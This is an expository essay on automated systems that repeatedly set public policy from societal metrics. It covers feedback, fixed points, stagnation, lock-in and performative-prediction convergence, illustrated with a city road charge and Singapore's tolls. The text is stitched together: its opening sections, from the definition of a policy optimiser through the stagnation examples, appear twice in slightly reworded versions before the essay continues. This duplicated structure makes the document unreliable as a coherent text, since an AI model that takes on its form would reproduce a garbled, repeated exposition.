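# Stagnation and adaptivity in automated systems that optimise societal metrics over time

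## What it means for a policy optimiser to settle, change or stagnate

A policy optimiser is an automated system that sets a public policy, measures how society fares under it with a number such as average income or reported wellbeing, and uses the measurement to set the policy again. No country runs its whole government this way, but parts of this process are in use. Singapore, for example, adjusts its road tolls according to the speed of traffic. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have all studied such loops, often using different terms.

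Such a loop may settle on one policy, cycle through the same few or keep changing. None of these shows by itself whether the loop is working well. A policy may stay the same because nobody has anything better to suggest, or it may change every month and still leave people with something worse than they could have.

### The loop

Suppose a city charges drivers to enter its centre. On the first of each month a computer resets the charge, with the aim of making an index of travel and clean air as high as possible. Each round has four steps:

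1. Measure. Road sensors record trip times and air monitors record pollution.
2. Estimate. The system combines the new readings with old ones to update its estimate of how the charge affects travel and air. The weight on the newest reading is the gain. With a gain of 1 only last month counts; with a gain near 0 one odd month hardly matters.
3. Choose. The system picks the charge with the highest predicted index.
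4. Observe the response. Drivers pay, change route, take the bus or stay at home, and what they do produces the readings for the next round.

The fourth step makes each month's data depend partly on the previous month's charge, so the city can't do the calculation just once.

An indicator is a number computed from measurements of a society, such as average trip time. The objective is the function of one or more indicators that the system has to maximise, here the index. The policy is the setting in force now, say $3. The policy rule says which setting follows from which observations, for instance "if traffic slows below a certain speed, add a dollar". (Machine-learning papers usually call the whole rule a "policy", which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

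The index also differs from what the city cares about. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes an objective function as turning complex inputs into a single number that serves as a proxy for an abstract goal.

### Many interests, one number

The simplest objective is a weighted sum. With travel and air each scored from 0 to 100, the index is *w* × travel + (1 − *w*) × air. Suppose a low charge scores 80 for travel and 40 for air, and a high charge scores 60 and 70. The low charge has the higher index when *w* = 0.7 (68 to 63), but the high charge does when *w* = 0.5 (65 to 60). The city cannot determine the right *w* by measurement.

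The same problem arises with people instead of indicators, since a commuter and a family living beside the main road will fare differently. Economists handle this with a social welfare function, which *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) defines as a function that scores each possible choice for society, with the highest-scoring choice being the one to adopt. A sum over people is one such function. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a wider family that includes the average, product and minimum of people's satisfaction levels. Suppose one charge leaves two residents at 9 and 1, and another leaves both at 4. The average favours the first charge (5 against 4), while the product (16 against 9) and the minimum (4 against 1) favour the second. Which of these functions makes sense depends on how far satisfaction levels can be compared between people.

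A simulation of American pandemic policy illustrates how much the choice of policy can depend on the weights. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), AI-designed policies produced 4.7% higher welfare at the federal level than the real-world policies did, under weights the researchers had calibrated. When the researchers raised the priority that states gave to health, the restrictions states had actually imposed were no longer the best ones, while the AI policies could adapt. These results come from a simulation, so the 4.7% is not a forecast for a real country. The arithmetic of the road charge shows the same dependence on weights without relying on this model.

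One could also keep competing values separate instead of adding them up. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health resources in Thailand, does this and lays out the trade-offs for people to deliberate on. But then the third step has no single "best" charge to pick, so the loop can't run unattended.

### What can change

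In the road-charge city, four things can change from month to month, and any of them can alter the charge or make it wrong.

Outside conditions can change. In Singapore, workplace restrictions eased from late March 2022 and traffic built up on the expressways. The city's toll system, Electronic Road Pricing (ERP), had not caused the extra traffic, but the Land Transport Authority's *Revision of ERP Rates* (2022) lists 19 time periods at eight locations where speeds had dropped below the target range and the toll was due to rise.

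People's behaviour can change in response to the policy, as when drivers find a side street or buy a season ticket for the train. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that deploying a decision system changes how the world behaves because other people and institutions adapt to it. They distinguish it from exogenous change, such as the seasons. Drift and feedback are shorter terms for nearly the same two kinds of change. Drift is change in conditions or values that the system did not cause, and feedback is change in behaviour, data or values that its policy causes.

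The system's estimates can change even when the city hasn't. A wet month or a faulty sensor can cause this, as can the gradual accumulation of data, which is the desirable cause.

People's values can also change. Residents may come to care more about clean air and less about travel speed, because of new medical findings (drift) or because a few years of quiet streets have led them to value quiet (feedback). Feedback of this kind can gradually become what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which shift in favour of what a person already has.

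A change in values is harder to handle than a change in conditions. If conditions change, the old objective still ranks the charges correctly, and the system only has to find the new best one. If values change, the objective itself is out of date, and a system that works perfectly will keep maximising it. Better speed sensors don't help. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that letting an AI system's objective evolve carries risks, but considers it a bigger risk for the objective to be badly out of line with the values of an evolving humanity. Berdoz and Wattenhofer instead assume that people's interests stay constant, because a promise to serve those interests in future "becomes ill-defined if these interests evolve with time". The assumption is a reasonable way to get a theorem, but it means the theorem doesn't cover changes in values.

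### What can stay the same

Stability can also describe the objective, the rule, the policy or the society. People often treat stability in one as stability in another, usually by arguing that because the machine has a fixed goal, it will freeze society in place.

A policy optimiser can keep changing its outputs while its target and rule stay fixed, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on and off all day. Singapore's road toll works in much the same way. According to the Ministry of Transport's *How ERP works as a speed booster*, the target is 45–65 km/h on expressways and 20–30 km/h on arterial roads, and the toll at a gantry falls when traffic is faster than that and rises when it is slower. The target speeds stayed the same when a single review cut tolls at six locations for the school holidays and added a dollar from January at four locations where speeds had fallen below the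 range (Land Transport Authority, *Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025*, 2025).

*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) considers an AI system with the standing goal of reducing economic inequality, and notes that the best tax policy would need continual adjustment as economic and social circumstances change.

The thermostat does, however, hold the room's temperature steady. An objective to keep a number within a range will, if it works, hold that number there, whereas an objective to make a number as high as possible sets no value at which it should settle. Even an indicator that is held steady is only a small part of a society. Traffic in a city could average 50 km/h for forty years while the people in the cars, their jobs and their reasons for travelling all changed.

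The rule can also change while the objective stays fixed, as when a year of data leads the road-charge system to raise the charge more steeply in winter. The policy can stay at $3 for a decade while the city doubles in size. So a fixed objective does not by itself imply a static society, and a policy that keeps changing is not evidence that its objective still matches what people want.

### Resting, circling and getting stuck

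A fixed point is a policy that the system chooses again after seeing its effects. For example, the Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 12 April 2021* (2021) reports that speeds on all of Singapore's arterial roads were generally within the target range with no toll, so the toll there stayed at $0 until the next review. Convergence is the approach to a fixed point over repeated rounds. In a cycle, the system keeps returning to policies it has left. A road charge might alternate between $4, which empties the roads, and $2, which fills them. If there are several fixed points, the starting point may determine which one the system reaches. The set of starting points that lead to a given fixed point is its basin of attraction.

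Drift can move the fixed point itself. Tracking error is the distance between the current policy or estimate and the one that would be best now. Adaptivity is the ability to move to a new best policy when conditions or values change. A system can converge well and still adapt poorly, for instance because its gain has shrunk to almost nothing.

Lock-in is a state that has become very hard to leave, whether or not it is good. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply the word to ideas, values or beliefs that reach "a dominant and persistent position", and their formal model requires the entrenchment to be irreversible. Trivedi and colleagues use the word more broadly, for cases where network effects, infrastructure and habit make escape "costly or impossible". The broader sense fits a road charge better. If firms have moved their warehouses to suit the charge and the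 city has borrowed against the revenue, the charge is locked in, even if nobody holds a strong belief about it.

A policy optimiser stagnates when it stays in a state even though it could reach another that is better by the values people hold at the time.

In the first case, the charge has been $3 for ten years. The city has tried $2 and $4, residents remember both, and hardly anyone wants either back. Under the definition, this is not stagnation, which seems right.

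In the second, the charge has also been $3 for ten years and the city is just as calm. But the system has never tried a charge that varies by the hour. Such a charge would give residents the shorter trips and cleaner air they already want, and they would reject the flat $3 if they had seen both. They don't complain because they don't know about the alternative. The definition counts this as stagnation, and again I think most people would agree on reflection.

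## What it means for a policy optimiser to settle, change or stagnate

A policy optimiser is an automated system that sets a public policy, measures how society fares under it using a number such as average income or reported wellbeing, and uses that measurement to set the policy again. No country runs its whole government this way, but some governments use parts of this arrangement. Singapore, for example, adjusts its road tolls according to the speed of traffic. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have studied such loops, often using different words for the same thing.

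Such a loop may settle on one policy, cycle through several or keep changing. Whether the policy changes does not show how well the loop is working, because a policy can stay the same when nobody has a better one to suggest, or change every month while the people under it are still left with something worse than they could have.

### The loop

Suppose a city charges drivers to enter its centre. On the first of each month a computer resets the charge, with the aim of making an index of travel and clean air as high as possible. Each round has four steps:

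1. Measure. Road sensors record trip times and air monitors record pollution.
2. Estimate. The system combines the new readings with old ones to update its estimate of how the charge affects travel and air. The weight on the newest reading is the gain. With a gain of 1 only last month counts; with a gain near 0 one odd month hardly matters.
3. Choose. The system picks the charge with the highest predicted index.
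4. Observe the response. Drivers pay, change route, take the bus or stay at home, and what they do produces the readings for the next round.

The fourth step makes each month's data depend partly on the previous month's charge. Without that step, this would be an ordinary calculation that the city could do just once.

An indicator is a number that someone computes from measurements of a society, such as average trip time. The objective is the function of one or more indicators that the system has to maximise, here the index. The policy is the setting in force now, say $3. The policy rule says which setting follows from which observations, for instance "if traffic slows below a certain speed, add a dollar". (Machine-learning papers usually call the whole rule a "policy", which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

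The index also differs from what the city cares about. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes an AI system with an objective function as turning complex inputs into a single number that serves as a proxy for an abstract goal.

### Many interests, one number

The simplest objective is a weighted sum. If travel and air are each scored from 0 to 100, the index is *w* × travel + (1 − *w*) × air. Suppose a low charge would score 80 for travel and 40 for air, and a high charge 60 for travel and 70 for air. The low charge has the higher index when *w* = 0.7, by 68 to 63, but the high charge does when *w* = 0.5, by 65 to 60. The city cannot determine the right *w* by measurement.

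The same problem arises with people instead of indicators, since a commuter and a family living beside the main road will fare differently. Economists handle this with a social welfare function, which *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) defines as a function that scores each possible choice for society, so that the highest-scoring choice is the one to adopt. A sum over people is one example. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) sets out a wider family that includes the average, product and minimum of people's satisfaction levels. Suppose one charge leaves two residents at 9 and 1, and another leaves both at 4. The first charge has the higher average (5 against 4), but the second has the higher product (16 against 9) and minimum (4 against 1). Which of these functions makes sense depends on how far different people's satisfaction levels can be compared.

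A simulation of American pandemic policy gives some idea of how much the best policy depends on the weights. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), AI policies gave 4.7% higher welfare at the federal level than the real-world policies did, under weights that the researchers had calibrated. When the researchers raised the priority that states gave to health, the restrictions that states had actually imposed were not the best ones, while the AI policies could adapt to the new objective. The 4.7% comes from a model, so it isn't a forecast for a real country. But the best policy would depend on the weights even if the model were wrong, as the arithmetic of the road charge also shows.

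One could keep competing values separate instead of adding them up. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health resources in Thailand, does this and lays out the trade-offs for people to deliberate on. But the third step then has no single "best" charge to pick, so the loop can't run unattended.

### What can change

Four things can change from month to month in the road-charge city, and any of them can alter the charge or make it wrong.

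Outside conditions can change. In Singapore, workplace restrictions eased from late March 2022 and traffic built up on the expressways. The toll system, Electronic Road Pricing (ERP), had not caused the extra traffic, but the Land Transport Authority's *Revision of ERP Rates* (2022) lists 19 time periods across eight locations where speeds had dropped below the target range and the toll was due to rise.

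People can change their behaviour in response to the policy. Drivers may find a side street or buy a season ticket for the train. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that deploying a decision system changes how the world behaves because other people, institutions and algorithms adapt to it. They distinguish it from exogenous change, such as the seasons. The terms drift and feedback make nearly the same distinction. Drift is change in conditions or values that the system did not cause, and feedback is change in behaviour, data or values that its policy causes.

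The system's estimates can change without any change in the city. A wet month or a faulty sensor can shift them. They can also shift for a good reason, as data slowly accumulates.

People's values can also change. Residents may come to care more about air quality and less about speed, because of new medical findings (drift) or because a few years of quiet streets have led them to value quiet (feedback). Such feedback can gradually produce what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which shift in favour of what a person already has.

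A change in values is harder to handle than a change in conditions. If conditions change, the old objective still ranks the charges correctly, and the system only has to find the one that now ranks highest. If values change, the objective itself is out of date, and a system that works perfectly will keep maximising it, however good its speed sensors are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that letting an AI system's objective evolve may carry risks, but argues that an objective badly out of line with the values of an evolving humanity is a bigger risk. Berdoz and Wattenhofer instead assume that people's interests stay constant, because a promise to serve those interests in future "becomes ill-defined if these interests evolve with time". That assumption is a reasonable way to get a theorem, but the theorem then doesn't apply to a city whose residents change their minds.

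### What can stay the same

Stability can describe the objective, the rule, the policy or the society. People often confuse these kinds of stability, usually by arguing that because the machine has a fixed goal, it will keep society from changing.

A policy optimiser can keep changing its outputs while its target and rule stay fixed, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on and off all day. Singapore's road toll works in much the same way. According to the Ministry of Transport's *How ERP works as a speed booster*, the target is 45–65 km/h on expressways and 20–30 km/h on arterial roads, and the toll at a gantry falls when traffic moves faster than that and rises when it moves slower. The target speeds stayed the same when a single review, described in the Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025* (2025), cut tolls at six locations for the school holidays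 and added a dollar from January at four locations where speeds had fallen below the range.

A tax system could behave the same way. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) considers an AI system with the standing goal of reducing economic inequality, and notes that the best tax policy would have to be adjusted continually as economic and social circumstances change.

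The thermostat does, however, hold the room's temperature steady. Similarly, if a system achieves an objective of the form "keep this number in this range", the number stays in that range. An objective of the form "make this number as high as possible" doesn't set a value at which the number should settle. Even a steady indicator covers only a small part of a society. Traffic in a city could average 50 km/h for forty years while the people in the cars, their jobs and their reasons for travelling all changed.

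The rule can also change while the objective stays fixed, as when a year of data leads the road-charge system to raise the charge more steeply in winter. The policy can stay at $3 for a decade while the city doubles in size. So a fixed objective does not by itself imply a static society, and a constantly changing policy is not evidence that its objective still matches what people want.

### Resting, circling and getting stuck

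A fixed point is a policy that the system chooses again after observing its effects. For example, the Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 12 April 2021* (2021) reports that speeds on all of Singapore's arterial roads had remained generally optimal with no toll, so the toll there stayed at $0 until the next review. Convergence is the approach to a fixed point over repeated rounds. A system cycles when it repeatedly returns to policies it has left. For instance, a road charge might go to $4, which empties the roads, then to $2, which fills them, then back to $4. If there are several fixed points, the starting point may determine which one the system reaches. A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

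Drift can move the fixed point. Tracking error is the distance between the current policy or estimate and the one that would be best now. Adaptivity is the ability to move to a new best policy when conditions or values change. A system can converge well and still adapt poorly, for instance because its gain has shrunk almost to zero.

Lock-in is a state that has become very hard to leave, whether or not it is good. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply the word to ideas, values or beliefs that reach "a dominant and persistent position", and their formal definition requires the entrenchment to be irreversible. Trivedi and colleagues use it more broadly, for states that network effects, infrastructure and habit make difficult or impossible to escape. The broader sense fits a road charge better, because if firms have moved their warehouses to suit the charge and the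 city has borrowed against the revenue, the charge is hard to remove even if nobody holds a strong belief about it.

A policy optimiser stagnates when it stays in a state although a reachable alternative is better by the values people hold at the time. Suppose the charge has been $3 for ten years. The city has tried $2 and $4, residents remember both, and hardly anyone wants either back or can think of anything better. If no reachable alternative is in fact better, the definition does not count this as stagnation, which seems correct.

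Now imagine a second city where the charge has also been $3 for ten years and the residents are just as calm. This city has never tried a charge that varies by the hour, which would give residents the shorter trips and cleaner air they already want. They would reject the flat $3 if they had seen the two side by side, but they don't complain because they don't know about the better option. The definition does count this as stagnation. Yet both cities could have the same charge, index and opinion polls for the past few years, so telling them apart requires evidence about an option the second city has never used.

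The phrase "by the values people hold at the time" allows an alternative to count as better even if residents don't know about it. But if they would like the hourly charge only because years of living with it had changed their tastes, it is not better by the values they hold today. A city could still get there through an improvement sequence, a chain of changes each of which people judge better by the preferences they hold just before making it. If "reachable" is taken literally, a bad state with no exit does not count as stagnant, since no alternative is in reach. It seems better to call that state locked in and bad, and to look for stagnation in the earlier period when people could still have left.

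A system can keep changing its policy and still stagnate. The city that swings between $2 and $4 is stagnating if a steady $3 would suit its residents better. Stagnation can also come, less obviously, from the system's design. The 2024 tax paper, *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, points out that policymakers must decide in advance which variables the system may manipulate and which data it may use. If bus lanes are not on the list, the road-charge system can adjust the charge forever without ever trying a bus lane.

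Singapore's road tolls show how hard it can be to tell whether a policy has stagnated. The Orchard shopping area has had no toll since the Covid lockdown of April 2020. The Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* reports that speeds there are persistently below the optimal range and that the authority is monitoring the area closely. The speed rule, applied mechanically, would lead to a toll. Whether the long absence of a toll is stagnation depends on whether people would prefer faster roads with a toll to slower roads without one, which speed readings don't measure.

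### Why hand policy to a machine, and why worry

One argument for automation, made by Berdoz and Wattenhofer, is that a parliament setting tax rates can only make educated guesses, because a small group of people cannot absorb all the economic data and pleas from citizens. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* adds an argument about scale, that police can enforce traffic laws but only an AI system could practically manage every movement of every vehicle. The paper adds the condition that everyone affected has good reason to accept the outputs, and warns that failure could lock unacceptable values into institutions.

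Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues from three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first job of politics. The second is that it should carry out the policies it judges best. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas. He concludes that AI should have the power to do so in those areas. Sætra assumes the third premise without defending it, and says his paper is "null and void" until it comes true. He sounded more cautious about technocracy in conversation on Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, where he advised against "trying to go all out".

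Sætra writes that policies under such a system would be "dynamic, always responding to changes in human preferences and behaviour". A fixed rule can respond to changes in behaviour, as Singapore's does, but responding to changes in preferences requires either an indicator that captures them or a new objective. Sætra leaves the goals of society to people, so his system is only as responsive to new values as the political process that sets its goals.

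The main worry is that a system trained on the past will fail once its own deployment has changed the world. Trivedi and colleagues define a "train-test-deploy gap" as a decision rule's performance on historical data minus its performance after people have responded to it. Suppose the city fits its model on years when entry was free. The data might show that hardly anyone uses the back streets, so the system might set a high charge, which then gives drivers a reason to use them. They also prove that, under certain conditions, pushing harder for performance on the old data makes real performance worse. Two of these conditions are that other people's adaptations harm the system's results and that their response is strong enough to outweigh the direct gain.

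Those conditions hold only partly for a road charge. Taking the bus to avoid the charge is a response the plan is meant to encourage, so the worry does not apply to it. The worry is serious for responses that undermine the plan, such as avoiding the charge by driving through residential streets. Finding out which kind of response is more common requires data.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a near-optimal policy rule exists if the model of the city makes predictions close enough to the truth for every state and every action. Their sufficient condition is that the error, measured as a divergence between probability distributions, stays below ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / 8Δ², where ε is the welfare shortfall society will tolerate, Δ is the full range of possible welfare and γ is the weight on the next period relative to this one. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerated shortfall of a tenth of the range, the bound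 is about eight billionths. A looser condition might also suffice, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge the practical difficulty and turn to the weaker aim of blocking actions that could lead to states from which even the best policy would be unsatisfactory.

The monthly road charge has an advantage over a system that is trained once and then deployed, because it keeps collecting data under its own charges and need not rely for long on data from the years when entry was free. But drivers then adjust to last month's charge while the system adjusts to the drivers, and whether the two settle depends on how strongly each reacts to the other.

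## When repeated optimisation reaches a fixed point

The road charge and drivers' behaviour each change in response to the other. The charge settles if each adjustment is smaller than the last. If the adjustments grow, the charge either swings more and more widely or moves faster and faster in one direction.

Machine-learning researchers study this loop as performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data on which its successor trains. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory. A survey with the same main title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people do and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that some forecast will come true even after publication,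 as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. On a plot of outcome against forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

So a fixed point often exists. Whether a system that keeps revising its policy will ever reach it is a harder question.

### Stable and optimal policies

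Perdomo and colleagues had predictive models in mind, such as a bank's model of who will default on a loan. If the model predicts a high risk, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Their definitions also fit a policy optimiser. The policy takes the place of the model, and the index with its sign reversed takes the place of the loss, which is the number that training makes as small as possible. They use four terms:

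- The distribution map gives, for each model, the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use.
- Repeated risk minimisation is plain retraining. The operator collects data under the current model, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys it and starts again.
- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining returns the same model, so this is a fixed point.
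- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate is scored on the data that *that candidate* would bring about.

A city can use the data it already has to check whether its charge is stable, but to check whether the charge is optimal, it would have to know how drivers would behave under every other charge. For this reason, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes optimal points as harder to find and to certify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there never contradict the model, even if a better model exists.

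### The road charge in numbers

Let *p* be the charge in dollars and θ the measured benefit per dollar of charge, from faster trips and cleaner air combined. The system maximises θ*p* − *p*²/2, where the second term is the burden on drivers, which grows faster than the charge. If the system treats θ as a fixed property of the city, its best choice is *p* = θ.

But θ depends on the charge. Suppose that θ = *s* + *bp*, where *s* is the part that would be there anyway and *b* is the strength of the feedback. If a higher charge persuades bus companies to add routes, each dollar gets more people out of their cars and *b* is positive. If drivers learn to use the side streets, *b* is negative. Each month the system measures θ under the current charge and sets the next charge equal to it, so

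*p*(next) = *s* + *bp*.

A charge *p* stays the same from one round to the next only if *p* = *s* + *bp*, so the fixed point is *s*/(1 − *b*). Every city in the table starts with a charge of $1, and *s* = 2.

| Month | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = −0.5 | *b* = −1.2 | *b* = −1.2, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
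| 3 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.91 | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fixed point | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With *b* = 0.5, the charge climbs steadily to $4. With *b* = −0.5, it overshoots by half as much each time and settles at $1.33. With *b* = −1.2, each overshoot is 1.2 times the last, and by the thirteenth revision the formula gives a negative charge. If the law doesn't allow negative charges, the charge then alternates between $0 and $2 indefinitely, even though a fixed point exists at $0.91.

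The last column shows the effect of damping. The system still computes *s* + *bp*, but it moves only halfway there from the current charge. The rule becomes *p*(next) = 1 − 0.1*p*, and the charge is within a cent of its fixed point after one month. Moving halfway amounts to a gain of 0.5, since it gives the old estimate and the new reading equal weight. In this city any step up to about nine tenths of the way would also work. (Noisy readings are a separate reason for taking small steps, and small steps have costs of their own.)

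Damping works here because the feedback opposes each change. It doesn't help if *b* is above 1. With *b* = 1.5 and full steps, a $3 charge rises to $6.50 and then $11.75. With half steps it rises to $4.75 and then about $6.94, so it still grows without limit, only more slowly.

### Why weak feedback dies out

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of what the table shows. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β, where the three symbols have these meanings:

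- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model moves. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they bring about are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of data into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. If the data move by *x*, the slope changes by at most β*x*.
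- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum curvature. If the loss is a bowl that curves at least this sharply, then changing its slope by *y* moves its lowest point by at most *y*/γ.

If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, and the slopes of the two losses differ by at most βε*d*. Retraining from each therefore gives two new models at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a constant factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that retraining has exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

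For the road charge, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition is that *b* lies between −1 and 1. The charge takes longer to settle the closer *b* is to either limit. A charge that starts $1 away from its fixed point gets within a cent in 7 months if *b* is 0.5, but takes 90 months if *b* is 0.95, and most cities will have changed by then.

Perdomo and colleagues show that without the curvature condition, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond. Suppose the city drops the *p*²/2 term, so the index is just θ*p*. The system then picks the highest allowed charge whenever θ is positive and the lowest whenever θ is negative. Even a tiny response that moves θ across zero sends the charge from one end of its range to the other.

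When feedback is too strong for retraining to reach the stable point, computing it another way is easy for a single charge, where it equals *s*/(1 − *b*), but may be infeasible for many policies that affect each other. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. That makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The proof covers losses as simple as the one in the road-charge example, with linear responses.

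### The resting place need not be the best one

At *b* = −0.5 the system settles on a charge of $1.33, where the index is about 0.89, although a charge of $1 would give an index of 1.0. To find the better charge, the city has to include the drivers' response in the index before maximising it. The index then becomes (2 − 0.5*p*)*p* − *p*²/2, or 2*p* − *p*², which peaks at *p* = 1. In general the best charge is *s*/(1 − 2*b*), provided *b* is below one half.

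The city in the table starts at this best charge of $1 but immediately moves away from it. At $1 the system measures θ = 1.5. If θ stayed there, a charge of $1.50 would raise the index from 1.0 to 1.125. But the higher charge sends more drivers onto the side streets, θ falls to 1.25 and the index drops to 0.75. The system keeps correcting such errors until the charge reaches $1.33, where no other charge would score better at the measured θ. If the index measures what residents value, the city is stagnating at $1.33.

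Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how much the loss changes when the data change. If the law caps the charge at $3, then *L* is 3 and the bound is 2 × 3 × 0.5, or $3. This covers the whole range of possible charges, so the bound is no help here, although the actual gap is only 33 cents. The theorem is more useful when ε is very small.

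Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the gap by separating learning from steering. A system can lower its loss by learning, which means fitting current conditions better, or by steering, which means moving people to conditions in which its loss is lower. Plain retraining optimises only for learning. Steering is sometimes the purpose of a policy, but it can also be a way to score well for bad reasons.

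A simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable forecast can differ from the optimal one. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though it raises the chance of heads to only 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and therefore easier to predict. So it isn't obvious that a system should always aim for the optimal point, at least when its objective is a proxy.

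### What if the influence is large?

One could object that all this depends on weak feedback, while automated systems often have a lot of influence. *Performative Power* (2022) gives an example from search advertising, where moving an advert from the second slot to the first raises its clicks by 21%. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran randomised experiments through a browser extension to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic by rearranging its results. The purpose of a public policy is usually to influence behaviour.

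This objection is partly right, but convergence depends on the effect on θ, the benefit *per dollar*. A charge could halve the traffic and still have *b* = 0 if every extra dollar did as much good as the one before. So a policy can have a large effect on society without having strong feedback on θ, although the feedback isn't guaranteed to be weak.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a reply for the case where it is strong. He assumes that the outcome has some part, possibly a small one, that doesn't depend on the model. He calls this the stable signal. If a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, the stable signal might be the video's quality, while the model's influence comes from showing a video more prominently when it has a high prediction. Hardt then adds a penalty δ on large predictions. In the notation of the road charge, his recursion is

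*p*(next) = (*s* + *bp*)/(1 + δ).

This is equivalent to the city multiplying the burden on drivers by 1 + δ. The penalty divides the feedback by 1 + δ, so the charge converges whenever the size of *b* is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore make the charge converge however strong the feedback is. With *b* = 1.5, where damping failed, a penalty of δ = 1 gives *p*(next) = 1 + 0.75*p*, and the charge settles at $4.

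But the penalty also moves the fixed point, to *s*/(1 + δ − *b*). With δ = 3 instead of δ = 1, the same city settles at $0.80 instead of $4. Without a penalty, the fixed point was −$4, which would mean paying people to drive in. Hardt acknowledges this and gives a formula for recovering the original fixed point from the penalised one. He claims that retraining finds the direction of the stable signal, so it ranks the alternatives correctly but doesn't get their absolute size right. In his example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet repeated optimisation still follows quality. That is enough for ranking videos, but a city setting a road charge needs the size, which this result doesn't provide.

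Damping therefore changes the system's path but not its fixed point, while a penalty changes where the system ends up. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation, the general name for such penalties, can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

When feedback is negative, a penalty can improve the charge the loop settles on. A penalty of exactly δ = −*b* moves the fixed point to *s*/(1 − 2*b*), the best charge. With *b* = −0.5 and δ = 0.5, the loop settles at $1 instead of $1.33. But the city has to know *b* to choose that penalty, and if it knows both *b* and *s*, it can work out the best charge directly.

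Hardt shows that two retraining steps are enough to find *b* if conditions stay constant. In the table's second column, the charge goes from 1.00 to 1.50 to 1.25. The second change is −0.5 times the first, so *b* = −0.5, and *s* follows by subtraction. This method needs very little data to estimate how people respond, but it relies on exact measurements and a linear response. A government that fits the wrong model to its public's responses can make errors that this calculation would never reveal.

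### When conditions keep changing

Hardt also lets *s* and *b*, which have been constant so far, change from round to round, and proves three results, provided the size of *b* always stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin. The effect of the starting point fades at a geometric rate, so two cities that start with different charges but face the same conditions end up with nearly the same charge. If conditions repeat in a regular pattern, the policy approaches a single repeating path. If conditions vary arbitrarily, there may be no single stable point to approach.

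The first result is reassuring because it means that an early mistake would not last forever in a loop that contracts. But such a loop can lose the influence of its starting point and still fail to keep up with change.

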